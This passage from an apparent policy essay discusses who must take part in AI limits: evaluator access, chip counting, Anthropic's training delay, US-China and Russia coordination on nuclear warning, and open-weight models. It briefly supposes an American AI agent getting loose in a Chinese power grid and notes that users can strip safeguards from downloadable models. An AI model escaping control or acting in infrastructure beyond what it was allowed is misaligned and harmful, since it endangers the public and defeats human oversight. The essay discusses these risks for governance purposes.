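Perplexity limits could probably work among a few American companies that want them to succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and those evaluators could run each model on a secret text. A limit between countries would require foreign inspectors to examine an unreleased model, which both governments would see as an opportunity to steal it. Counting chips in large data centres seems a more realistic start, although it would miss small or hidden sites.

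### Who has to take part

A company or country can take some precautions alone because they are worthwhile whatever its rivals do. These include monitoring agents, protecting a model's weights from theft and keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Unlike the pauses after the July attacks, the training delay was not a response to a particular incident. It shows that a leading company will delay training for weeks on its own, though many of its employees want a much greater slowdown.

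The United States and China can do most of what is needed by themselves when the danger arises between them. In a crisis near Taiwan, or if an American AI agent got loose in a Chinese power grid, one government would need to explain the situation to the other. Companies in the two countries also build most of the world's strongest models, so a joint limit would initially cover most of those models.

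An agreement between Washington and Beijing would do much less about a false warning in Moscow. Russia has far more nuclear warheads than China, and its officers mistook a research rocket for a possible attack in 1995. Rules on AI in nuclear warning would therefore have to include Russia, which has resisted even general language about human control. Other countries matter more as their AI developers catch up. A company elsewhere that is eight months behind and keeps its pace will reach a limit set at today's frontier in eight months, and can then exceed it.

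Models that anyone can download are even harder to cover. MacCarthy and Schonander note that users can modify them without the developer's knowledge. Users can also remove built-in safeguards. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes safety tests for every model, with the United States barring cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign models that fail. This would reach most businesses, because they depend on such services, but it would not stop someone who already had a copy.

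China's participation would help because its companies release many of the best downloadable models. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed and available only to approved users. If it does, the two governments could test the strongest models before release, which matters because neither can recall a model's weights once a company has published them.
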